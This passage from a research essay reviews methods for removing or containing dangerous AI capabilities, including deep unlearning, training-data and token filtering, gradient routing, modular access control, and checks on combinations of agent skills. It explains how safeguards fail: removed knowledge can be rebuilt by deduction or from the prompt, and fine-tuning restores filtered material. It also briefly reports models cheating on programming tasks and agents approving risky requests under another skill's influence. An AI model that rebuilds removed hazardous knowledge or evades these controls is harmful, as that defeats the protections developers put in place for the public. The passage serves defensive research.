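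To define this exactly, let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of rules, such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z". The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. This is the same operation as the closure of a set of capabilities in Spera's model, with facts in place of capabilities. If a method removes the set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

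k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

where K ∖ U means the facts in K that are not in U.

A minimal deletion set is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, while removing only some of them does not. The family has two such sets. Each contains the fact that Ann is Cora's grandmother and one of the two parent links. The developer needs to delete only one of the two sets.

This can make deep unlearning much easier than you would expect from the number of routes to the target. In the earlier example, over a million sets of tools could supply the 20 ingredients of a forbidden result, but removing both tools for any one ingredient would block every set.

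Wu and colleagues measure how close a method comes to deep unlearning by its recall:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal deletion sets M

The vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set. Deleting only the grandmother fact gives a recall of 1/2, because each minimal set contains two facts and the method removed one of them. The target can still be deduced from what remains, as it can with any recall below 1, because a method that blocked every route would have removed at least one minimal set completely. A recall of 0.9 may therefore offer no more protection than 0.5 against someone who can reason.

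A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts the model still knows among those outside the best-matching minimal set. A perfect method would score 1 on both measures.

The researchers tested this with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, plus 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time. Their methods included gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the target fact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the target less likely while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change in weights, the reverse of adding a task vector to give a model a skill.

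The table shows the average share of other facts that each model kept once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 66% | 53% | 56% |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 62% | 41% | 56% |
| Llama2-7b | 77% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama3-8b | 72% | 74% | 63% |

Even in the best result, deleting a single fact meant losing about 160 of the 700 others, or nearly a quarter. A fourth method, which adjusts the probabilities of the next word, did far worse. Gradient ascent could delete the target alone without much damage, so most of the loss came from trying to remove the facts that supported it. Some targets required removing more than ten facts.

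The damage was also uneven. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts. A developer who checked only a model's general knowledge after unlearning could therefore miss most of the harm to closely related subjects.

Wu and colleagues examined what follows from the remaining facts, but did not test whether the models would draw the conclusion. This hardly matters when the removed fact is who someone's grandparent is, because a user can easily work that out. Family relationships are also unusually hard to unlearn, since the same relationship often follows from several others by rules that have no exceptions. A detail about a laboratory procedure may not be deducible from other facts in this way.

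### Larger models and indirect questions

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to much larger models and to facts from the Harry Potter books that the models had already learned. For instance, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still retain the fact that they have the same parents.

For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched for paths, which are chains of other facts that together support the target. They then compared deleting only the target, deleting it with all the supporting facts found, and deleting it with a smaller set that still breaks every path found. To choose the smaller set, they added up the model's confidence in each fact and looked for the set with the lowest total. In the family tree, they would delete whichever parent link the model was less sure of.

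The table gives their results for gradient ascent. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact.

| Model and deletion | Average path score | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Target only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
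| All supports | 0.96 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Cheapest cut | 0.93 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Target only | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| All supports | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Cheapest cut | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Deleting all the supports made Gemma useless, so its perfect path score means little. The minimum cut avoided this but left many paths at least partly usable.

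The Qwen results are more surprising, because deleting only the target had already broken or weakened most of the paths. Gradient ascent evidently damaged related facts too, even though this "superficial" unlearning was aimed only at the target. That did not happen when the researchers used LoRA adapters. Across five unlearning methods, deleting only the target gave path scores between −0.64 and 0.11, where a negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts. How well the supporting facts survive therefore depends heavily on how the developer changes the model.

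The minimum cut also can't block paths that the search misses. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 usable paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph the researchers built from the books. The task became harder as the number of targets grew, and a dangerous field of knowledge may contain thousands of facts. On Qwen, the average path score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

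Like the family experiment, this one measured whether a model kept the supporting facts, not whether it used them to rebuild the target. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by asking indirect questions after unlearning. For example, they asked on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. Other questions required the model to eliminate alternatives or to reason backwards from a false consequence.

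The results varied greatly with the type of question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the task-vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5 percent of its original level on chain questions like the one about citizenship, but by only 27.6 percent on backward questions. On Qwen3-14B, a method called PALU reduced accuracy on direct questions by 80.4 percent and left it almost unchanged on backward ones, so a developer who tested only direct questions would have thought the knowledge was mostly gone.

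But a correct indirect answer doesn't prove that the model rebuilt the deleted fact. Answering the citizenship question requires that fact as a hidden step, and the question gives no other obvious way to infer it. If the model still answers correctly, the method probably suppressed the direct answer without removing the fact. To rule this out, researchers need a model that never learned the fact.

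### Why never having seen the data may not be enough

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a general argument against unlearning. It starts from exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. No method can remove the data's influence more completely. If even such a model can produce the forbidden content, better unlearning methods won't solve the problem.

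In their example, a model learns that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer decides that the model must not reason about tigers and trains a new model on data that never mentions them. The new model still learns the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, and "cat", which it needs for house pets. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but it would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

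The user has restored the concept through in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without changes to its weights. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and they conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They report no experiments, so they don't show how often the argument applies to real cases.

A model can rebuild removed knowledge only if the knowledge that remains is sufficient. A tiger's appearance is an easy case because it can be described by combining familiar concepts. That description doesn't imply how long tigers are pregnant or what they eat in a particular forest, though the model could guess from other big cats, and its guesses might be good.

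What the deletion achieved also depends on how much the user has to supply. It achieved very little if the model can do the difficult work from a short description. If the user has to provide a long, exact procedure, the dangerous knowledge came from the user, and the model may add only convenience. Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the argument.

No method can remove knowledge more completely than never training the model on the data, but a developer can go further and make the model worse at using knowledge that someone gives it. The experiments with filtered data include an example.

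### The case for filtering

The best evidence that removal can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Training from scratch is expensive, but it avoids the question of whether an unlearning method merely hid the knowledge.

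The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. The stronger version removed every flagged document, 8.42 percent of the main training set. In the weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

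To measure the effect, the researchers used a public test of harmless biology questions that cover knowledge close to what a dangerous project would require. On the standard version, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model sees each answer separately and is scored on the probability it assigns to each. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

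It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material, even with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on an unwanted subject. It did about as well as filtering on the ordinary tests, but quickly stopped working after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subjects.

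A model that resists one set of attacks may not resist others, though. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model from which information is absent will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

The filter probably worked so well partly because it was crude. It removed every document with two suspicious terms, including many that a more careful reviewer would have kept, and many of the surrounding facts went with them. In the family example, this is like losing every document that mentions either Ann or Ben. The filter assessed each document separately, so it was still a part-level control, but it removed so much related material that it had a good chance of removing a necessary fact from every route to the answer, without anyone having to identify those routes first.

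### Removing words instead of documents

A developer who removes whole documents to filter out dangerous knowledge also loses the harmless text in them. For example, a news report about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving the closely related subject of biology. A small classifier marked the tokens in each document that conveyed medical knowledge.

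They either masked or removed these tokens. With masking, the model could read a medical token while predicting the rest of the text, but training did not reward it for predicting that token. With removal, they replaced the token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores on most other subjects hardly changed, though biology scores fell slightly. When answering health questions in their own words, models trained with token filtering were correct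 much less often.

This is fairly direct evidence that removed knowledge is not easy to rebuild. The models kept most of their biology knowledge but did not reconstruct medicine from it. The effect also grew with model size. If larger models were already working out the missing subject from what remained, we would expect the effect to shrink.

When the researchers later fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model trained with removal needed about four times as much text as the masked model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The masked model had never been trained to produce medical words, but it had seen them in context and apparently learned something useful from that. A filter that leaves hints in place will probably be weaker than one that doesn't, as the experiment with the hidden city also suggests.

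Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that slip through a filter or that a search tool supplies. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, so their experiments don't show whether this happens in models hundreds of times larger. They also point out that their classifier detects text *about* the unwanted subject, while text about something else may still improve the unwanted ability. For example, a programming course that never mentions attacks could improve a model's ability to attack computers, and a filter for text about attacks wouldn't remove it.

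### Information in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find this kind of information itself.

This result fits the argument in *UnUnlearning*, but it is a mild form of the problem. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so a model only had to find the answer in the text. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine several papers into a working plan or notice an error in one of them. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little in such cases.

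After the researchers added circuit breaking to a filtered model, it tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer. In that sense, it was safer than a model that had simply never seen the data. But when they first fine-tuned the models on the missing material and then supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

### What the filtering tests could not detect

The tests of filtered models were not designed to detect rebuilding, so their good results don't establish whether the models could work out what was removed. In the biology experiment, the models chose among listed answers or assigned a probability to each. They had not been trained to follow instructions or to solve problems by reasoning at length. The work on two-hop questions found that models sometimes succeed only when they write out the steps, which the filtered models did not do in these tests.

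Many of the questions also couldn't be answered by reasoning. Some asked what researchers had observed in a particular experiment, which a model couldn't deduce even if it knew all of general biology. Low scores on such questions show that the model lacks those facts, but give little evidence about whether it can work out facts that do follow from what it still knows.

The unlearning experiments have the opposite bias. The researchers chose family relationships because they follow from one another, and in the Harry Potter experiment they picked the facts with the most supporting paths. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because the evidence that removal fails comes mainly from facts that are easy to deduce, while the evidence that it works comes mainly from facts that are hard or impossible to deduce.

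Model size adds to the uncertainty. In September 2026, ordinary unlearning research used models with around 30 billion weights, but the filtered models had 6.9 billion or fewer. Nobody has published a comparable test on a filtered model as capable as Mythos Preview. Such a model would know more facts and be better at combining them, which would help it rebuild what a filter removed.

### When rebuilding is plausible

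Rebuilding is most plausible when the missing fact follows in a few steps from common knowledge. Deleting such a fact achieves little, because both the model and the user can deduce it from other facts, which appear in many documents that nobody would think to remove. A developer could remove those other facts too, but the experiments with families and with Harry Potter suggest that this often does a lot of damage.

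Rebuilding is much less plausible when the missing knowledge consists of specific details that could easily have been different. Suppose a potter has lost the recipe for a glaze. A model that knows general chemistry can explain what a glaze is and list suitable ingredients. But if the recipe depends on five settings, such as the firing temperature and the proportion of one mineral, and each has 20 plausible values, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible recipes. Better reasoning can't narrow these down if chemistry gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

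Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, however. If the potter can test each setting separately, 100 trials are enough to try every value. If only a finished pot shows whether all five settings were right, the search could take millions of trials. So the difficulty of rebuilding knowledge depends heavily on how quickly and clearly someone can tell that a guess is wrong.

Filtering details out of training data should give more protection in biology than against cyber attacks, because missing details are harder to recover through experiments in biology. An agent can run a program, see what happens and try again within seconds. Mythos Preview found software flaws that nobody had reported, and it got the details by examining the software. Filtering every known flaw out of its training data would not have removed the programs themselves. In biology, a single experiment can take days and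 requires practical skill, which many novices in the laboratory trial seemed to lack.

Long chains of deduction are another obstacle, because small error rates add up, as the earlier calculation for a twenty-step task showed, and a model may be unable to check its early deductions. Even if one of its attempts succeeded, the model might not know which. A user can check the family tree conclusion at a glance, but may have to carry out an unfamiliar procedure to discover a mistake in it.

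For premise 4, this means that deleting individual facts is weak protection against anyone who can reason from what remains. Removing a whole subject can be strong protection if the subject depends on details found nowhere else, but legitimate users also lose the subject unless the developer can restore it for them, for instance by confining it to removable weights.

A direct test would sort the questions by whether their answers can be deduced from the data the filter left in. Researchers could train a filtered model to reason at length on unrelated problems, then ask it both kinds of question and let it write out its steps. If its scores rose only on the deducible questions, it would be rebuilding knowledge, and the size of the increase would show how much. Comparing it with an unfiltered model given the same reasoning training would show how much knowledge was still missing. O'Brien and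 colleagues have released their models, so researchers could run a small version of this experiment without repeating the expensive work of training a filtered model from scratch.

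## Ways to control capabilities when parts can combine

Filtering a subject out of the training data removes it for everyone, including doctors and security researchers with good reasons to use it. A developer could train one model with the subject and another without it, but training a large model twice is very expensive. Gradient routing, a method introduced in 2024, needs only one training run. The model trains on all the data, but most of what it learns about the chosen subject goes into a small set of weights that the developer can later switch off.

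### Confining a subject to removable weights

Ordinary training adjusts every weight after each batch of text, so knowledge of biology ends up spread across the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevent this with a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a few units in every layer for the unwanted subject. In their larger model, these were 1 of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and 64 of 4,096 other units. They then divide the training text into three groups:

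| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

When the model trains on text about the subject, the developer sets the gradients for the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights can learn from this text. The developer also switches off the reserved weights for some of the other text, so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

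The unlabelled text matters because no classifier finds every relevant document. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With masking, a missed document can change all the weights, but the reserved weights already specialise in its subject and absorb most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

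They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. Larger models retained less Spanish from the unlabelled text, though the largest in the comparison had only 64 million weights.

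The researchers also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to match the result, so a higher figure means a greater loss of ability.

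| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology. It damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but far more than the weak filter. It also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, while the filtered models improved because they trained for the same time on data with a larger share of general text.

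Retraining the masked model until it matched an ordinary model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as with the strict filter. It took only 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge had been removed by unlearning after training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a separate module for each of several subjects. Each layer has a core network, which is always on, and adds the output of any modules that are switched on:

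output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run produced 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. They compared five of these versions with models trained separately on filtered data. The five versions performed about as well, for a fifth of the training compute. The method still gave results close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, though the researchers trained only one copy at each of the largest sizes.

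They also tested what happens when only half of the training data has labels. With the module for a subject turned off, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Routing therefore works better than filtering when labels are missing, but the removal is far from complete. Some of the remaining performance probably comes from general knowledge of language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

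Removing a subject thoroughly also conflicts with keeping the model useful on that subject for people with permission to use it. With Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, the model was already poor at biology before they removed the reserved weights. An ordinary model could match it with 85 percent less computing power. Looser settings reduced that gap to 30 percent, but the loss of biology ability after removal also fell, from 99 to 88 percent. Roland and colleagues made a similar compromise by letting text about a restricted subject update the core half the time.

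Larger experiments concern behaviour instead of knowledge. For example, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a model with 32 billion weights from learning to cheat on programming tasks.

### Whether the rest of the model could rebuild it

Removing a module should protect specific, arbitrary details about as well as filtering does, if the labels were good. But as with filtering, Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

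Facts that follow from other knowledge are harder to remove. Masking usefully preserved more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but a model could use that knowledge to deduce some of the missing biology. We don't know whether this happens, because both studies measured how well the models predicted text and did not ask them to reason about what was missing. Removable modules would make this easier to test, because researchers could ask the same model questions with deducible and non-deducible answers, and compare its results with the module on and off.

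A more basic problem is that routing can isolate a capability only if the model learns it from data on a distinct subject. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from ordinary computer code. Switching off the module should remove much of what it learned from the papers, but probably not the model's ability to find a flaw by reading a program. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, routing would have left much of that ability in the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

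The model's performance on virology also stayed the same when all four of their modules were on, although it had never trained in that configuration. With LoRA adapters, performance fell when all were active. This makes the modules more convenient for someone who needs two subjects, but approving each subject separately is again a part-level control. The researchers measured performance one subject at a time, so we can't tell whether two modules together allow something that neither allows alone.

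### Checking everything an agent holds

For agent skills, a set-level check is fairly simple because the owner has a list of what is installed. Wang and colleagues propose running one whenever someone installs a skill:

1. Combine the capabilities of all the installed skills.
2. Add the capabilities of the new skill.
3. Find any forbidden pattern that the larger set matches and the old set did not.
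4. Block the installation if such a pattern is critical, give a warning if it is less serious, and otherwise allow it.

A second mode shows a person which installed skills form a forbidden pattern with the new one, and the evidence for it, so that they can judge. Both modes took less than a millisecond per installation on the collection of 1,520 skills.

The check covers combinations of any size, but it can find only the patterns on its list and depends on accurate labels for each skill's capabilities. It also warns only when a pattern is new. Suppose an owner accepts a warning about reading files and sending data. If a later skill creates another route of the same kind, the main check gives no warning, and the owner has to notice the route in the second mode. More than half of the 1,520 skills matched a forbidden pattern by themselves, so installing one of them can prevent warnings about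 later combinations that match the same pattern. An agent with an unrestricted command line may match most of the patterns before anyone installs a skill.

False alarms are likely to be a problem too. Ten skills drawn at random from the 651 that passed individually would contain about ten flagged pairs on average. Nearly three of those would match the pattern for using credentials and sending data, which is serious enough to block an installation. Yet most of the sampled cases of that pattern were rejected in the human audit. People who see mostly false alarms will probably start to ignore the check or turn it off.

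Examining combinations before anyone installs them would be much more work for a registry. The table uses assumed times of one millisecond per set for a computer and five minutes per set for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

| Skills in each set | Number of sets from 651 skills | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211,575 | 3.5 minutes | 9 years |
| 3 | 45,770,725 | 13 hours | 1,900 years |
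| 4 | 7,414,857,450 | 86 days | 309,000 years |

A computer can easily check every triple against a list of patterns, but people can't review them all. Testing an agent with each triple would also be impractical, because every trial takes time and money.

The install-time check avoids this problem for an owner because it combines all the installed capabilities, which covers every pair and triple at once. A registry could also skip triples under Wang and colleagues' policy, because each forbidden three-capability pattern contains a forbidden two-capability pattern. Any set of skills that breaks the policy therefore contains a single skill or a pair of skills that already breaks it. The registry would need to check triples separately if the policy allowed every pair of capabilities but forbade three together, as in the earlier example of untrusted messages, private records and an outgoing connection.

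### Keeping skills apart

The agent program can allow both skills but restrict what passes between them, instead of rejecting the combination. Wang and colleagues suggest that the program ask the owner for confirmation when data moves from a file-reading skill to an unrelated network skill, or that it block skills from sharing information unless the owner permits it. They did not measure how well either method works.

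In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the harmful result almost never occurred when only one of the two skills was installed. This gives a rough idea of how much isolating skills from each other could achieve. Perfect isolation might bring the rate of harmful results close to zero, but it would also prevent legitimate tasks that need both skills.

A more selective method, which Wang and colleagues also mention, attaches a list of permitted uses to each piece of data. When a tool processes the data, the result keeps only the uses that both the data and the tool permit. For example, if a private file permits summarising and saving, and a tool permits summarising and sending, the result permits only summarising, so the agent can't send it anywhere. Installing another tool ordinarily adds to what an agent can do with a file, but under this method each processing step can only preserve or reduce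 the permitted uses. This gives the system a safety property that still holds when its parts are combined, as in some older work on computer security.

These limits are difficult to enforce because anything a language model writes after reading a private file might contain information from that file. A strict system would have to restrict everything the model writes afterwards, so the agent might soon be unable to send an ordinary email. A looser system would need a reliable way to tell which sentences depend on the file.

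One skill can also influence another without passing on any private data, so a rule about where files may go would not prevent this influence. In Xie and colleagues' approval test, models approved risky requests roughly twice as often when another skill gave a favourable assessment.

An agent that writes its own skills can store safety conditions with them. In *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an agent practises tasks and learns from its successes, failures and any violations of a safety policy. A skill for submitting a form might then require the agent to verify that the user has consented. If the condition isn't met, the agent can't use the stored procedure and has to plan the step from scratch. Compared with earlier methods, *SkillHarness* reduced the share of unsafe skills by 57.1 percent and improved task success by 19 percent on average.

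These conditions depend on the current situation, so they could block some dangerous combinations that a review of separate skills would miss. But the agent learns them only from problems it encounters during practice, so a dangerous combination that never came up may have no condition to stop it. A language model also has to judge whether each condition holds.

### Testing the whole system

Developers can reply that they don't need to know how a model's skills combine, because they already test for the dangerous result. AISI's simulated attacks, for example, measure whether a model can complete the attack, wherever its skills came from. This is a strong answer to premise 4, because a good test of the whole system is a set-level control and also covers skills in the weights that nobody has listed. Both this kind of test and a list of forbidden patterns can miss a danger that nobody anticipated.

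Twenty skills that an owner can switch on or off give 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible configurations. But removing capabilities from a safe set leaves it safe, as *Runaway Reaction* also points out for pairs of skills. One test with all twenty switched on would therefore cover every smaller set.

This works for what an agent can do, but its behaviour can be different. In Wang and colleagues' control experiment, models complied with a harmful request most often when they had no skills installed. Testers should therefore try the agent with everything switched on, with nothing switched on, and in a few common configurations in between.

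The greater difficulty is that systems change after the test. Cheng and colleagues' small model became significantly better at combining two kinds of knowledge after training on 50 examples. A model that keeps learning during use could see that many examples in an ordinary week. Suppose an agent has 100 skills and adds one a day, and a full evaluation takes two weeks. By the time the results arrive, the agent has 14 skills and 1,491 pairs of skills that it did not have when the test began.

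Developers therefore need rules for when to test again. A rule based on the calendar or the amount of new training would catch large changes, but it could miss a small one that supplies the last missing part. Relevant changes include:

- further training, even on harmless subjects, because it may teach the model to combine skills
- new skills, tools, accounts or permissions
- new stored information, such as private data in the agent's notes
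- a larger budget for each task, since more attempts make an unreliable combination more likely to work

Running a full evaluation after every such change would be too slow for an agent that learns daily. A developer could instead run the set-level check after each change, plus a short test of how well the model joins familiar steps. The developer would then run a full evaluation if the check found a new route to something forbidden or if the model had become noticeably better at joining steps. The short test would need to detect small improvements, because a small improvement at each step can make a large difference over a long task.

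### Updating one module at a time

Modular systems make changes easier to track because each update can replace one part and leave the others alone. Software companies already number their releases, try them out before making them public, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, adapt this practice to the skill modules of a simulated robot. They treat a new version as a candidate that has to pass four checks:

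- interface: whether the rest of the system can still call the module
- policy: whether the existing safety rules still constrain it
- behaviour: whether it acts in new or unsafe ways
- recovery: whether the system can still stop it or return to the old version

The candidate version first runs in an isolated test environment, then alongside the live version without controlling the robot. If it does well, it takes over, and monitoring continues.

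The researchers ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Immediately installing every upgrade gave a task success rate of 72.9 percent, but by the last round, 60 percent of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4 percent and no activations were unsafe. Running candidates alongside the live version revealed 40 percent of the faults, which the isolated tests had missed. Rolling back to an older version worked in 79.8 percent of the cases where a module began to go wrong after activation.

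Qin and colleagues report less favourable results for such safeguards in their study of modules that took turns controlling a robot arm. Their gate for new versions rejected all twelve faulty modules they had planted, though they note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5 percent of the good ones. A separate detector, designed to flag modules that had got worse while in use, caught nine of the twelve faults.

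The same study included a safety layer that screened each of the robot's actions. The layer reduced rule violations by 98 to 100 percent on five of six tasks, but it discarded so many actions that the robot never completed any of the six. A control on combinations of skills could fail in the same way, for instance by blocking every skill that uses the network, so tests of these controls need to measure useful work as well as prevented harm.

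Even with good checks, a developer has to decide which combinations to retest after an update. If a system has 20 modules and one changes, 19 of the 190 pairs contain it, as do 171 of the 1,140 triples. In general, the changed module appears in k/n of the sets of size k, where n is the number of modules. Retesting only these sets saves a lot of work, but their number still grows quickly.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, looked for a way to reduce the testing needed after a module is updated. Their main task required two simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole, with separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. One module succeeded 88 percent of the time when tested alone, while no other candidate exceeded 32 percent. Including the strong module changed the success rate of a whole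 sequence by up to 52 percentage points. A module's score when tested alone was therefore a useful guide to which updates mattered.

They used this to design a test that takes less effort. If the new version of a module is clearly better or worse than the old one when tested alone, the developer relies on that result. If the two are close, the developer tests the whole sequence. Over 48 update decisions, this method agreed with a more careful evaluation 81.25 percent of the time, with half the effort of retesting every sequence. Retesting everything agreed 75 percent of the time, partly because it allowed small drops in performance that the careful evaluation counted as failures. The gap in agreement is only three decisions, so the evidence for saving effort is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

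This method looks for updates that break a system, but a test for dangerous capabilities has to look for updates that make a harmful combination work. A developer concerned with reliability can accept a clearly better module without much further testing. For dangerous capabilities, the rule would have to change so that a large improvement triggers more tests of the combinations that contain the module, because the improved module might complete a dangerous sequence. The robot researchers also had a list of the sequences that used each module, but the dangerous combination may be one that nobody has tried.

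Rollback also can't undo an information leak. If an agent has already sent a file, restoring an earlier version of its network skill can prevent another leak but can't retrieve the file.
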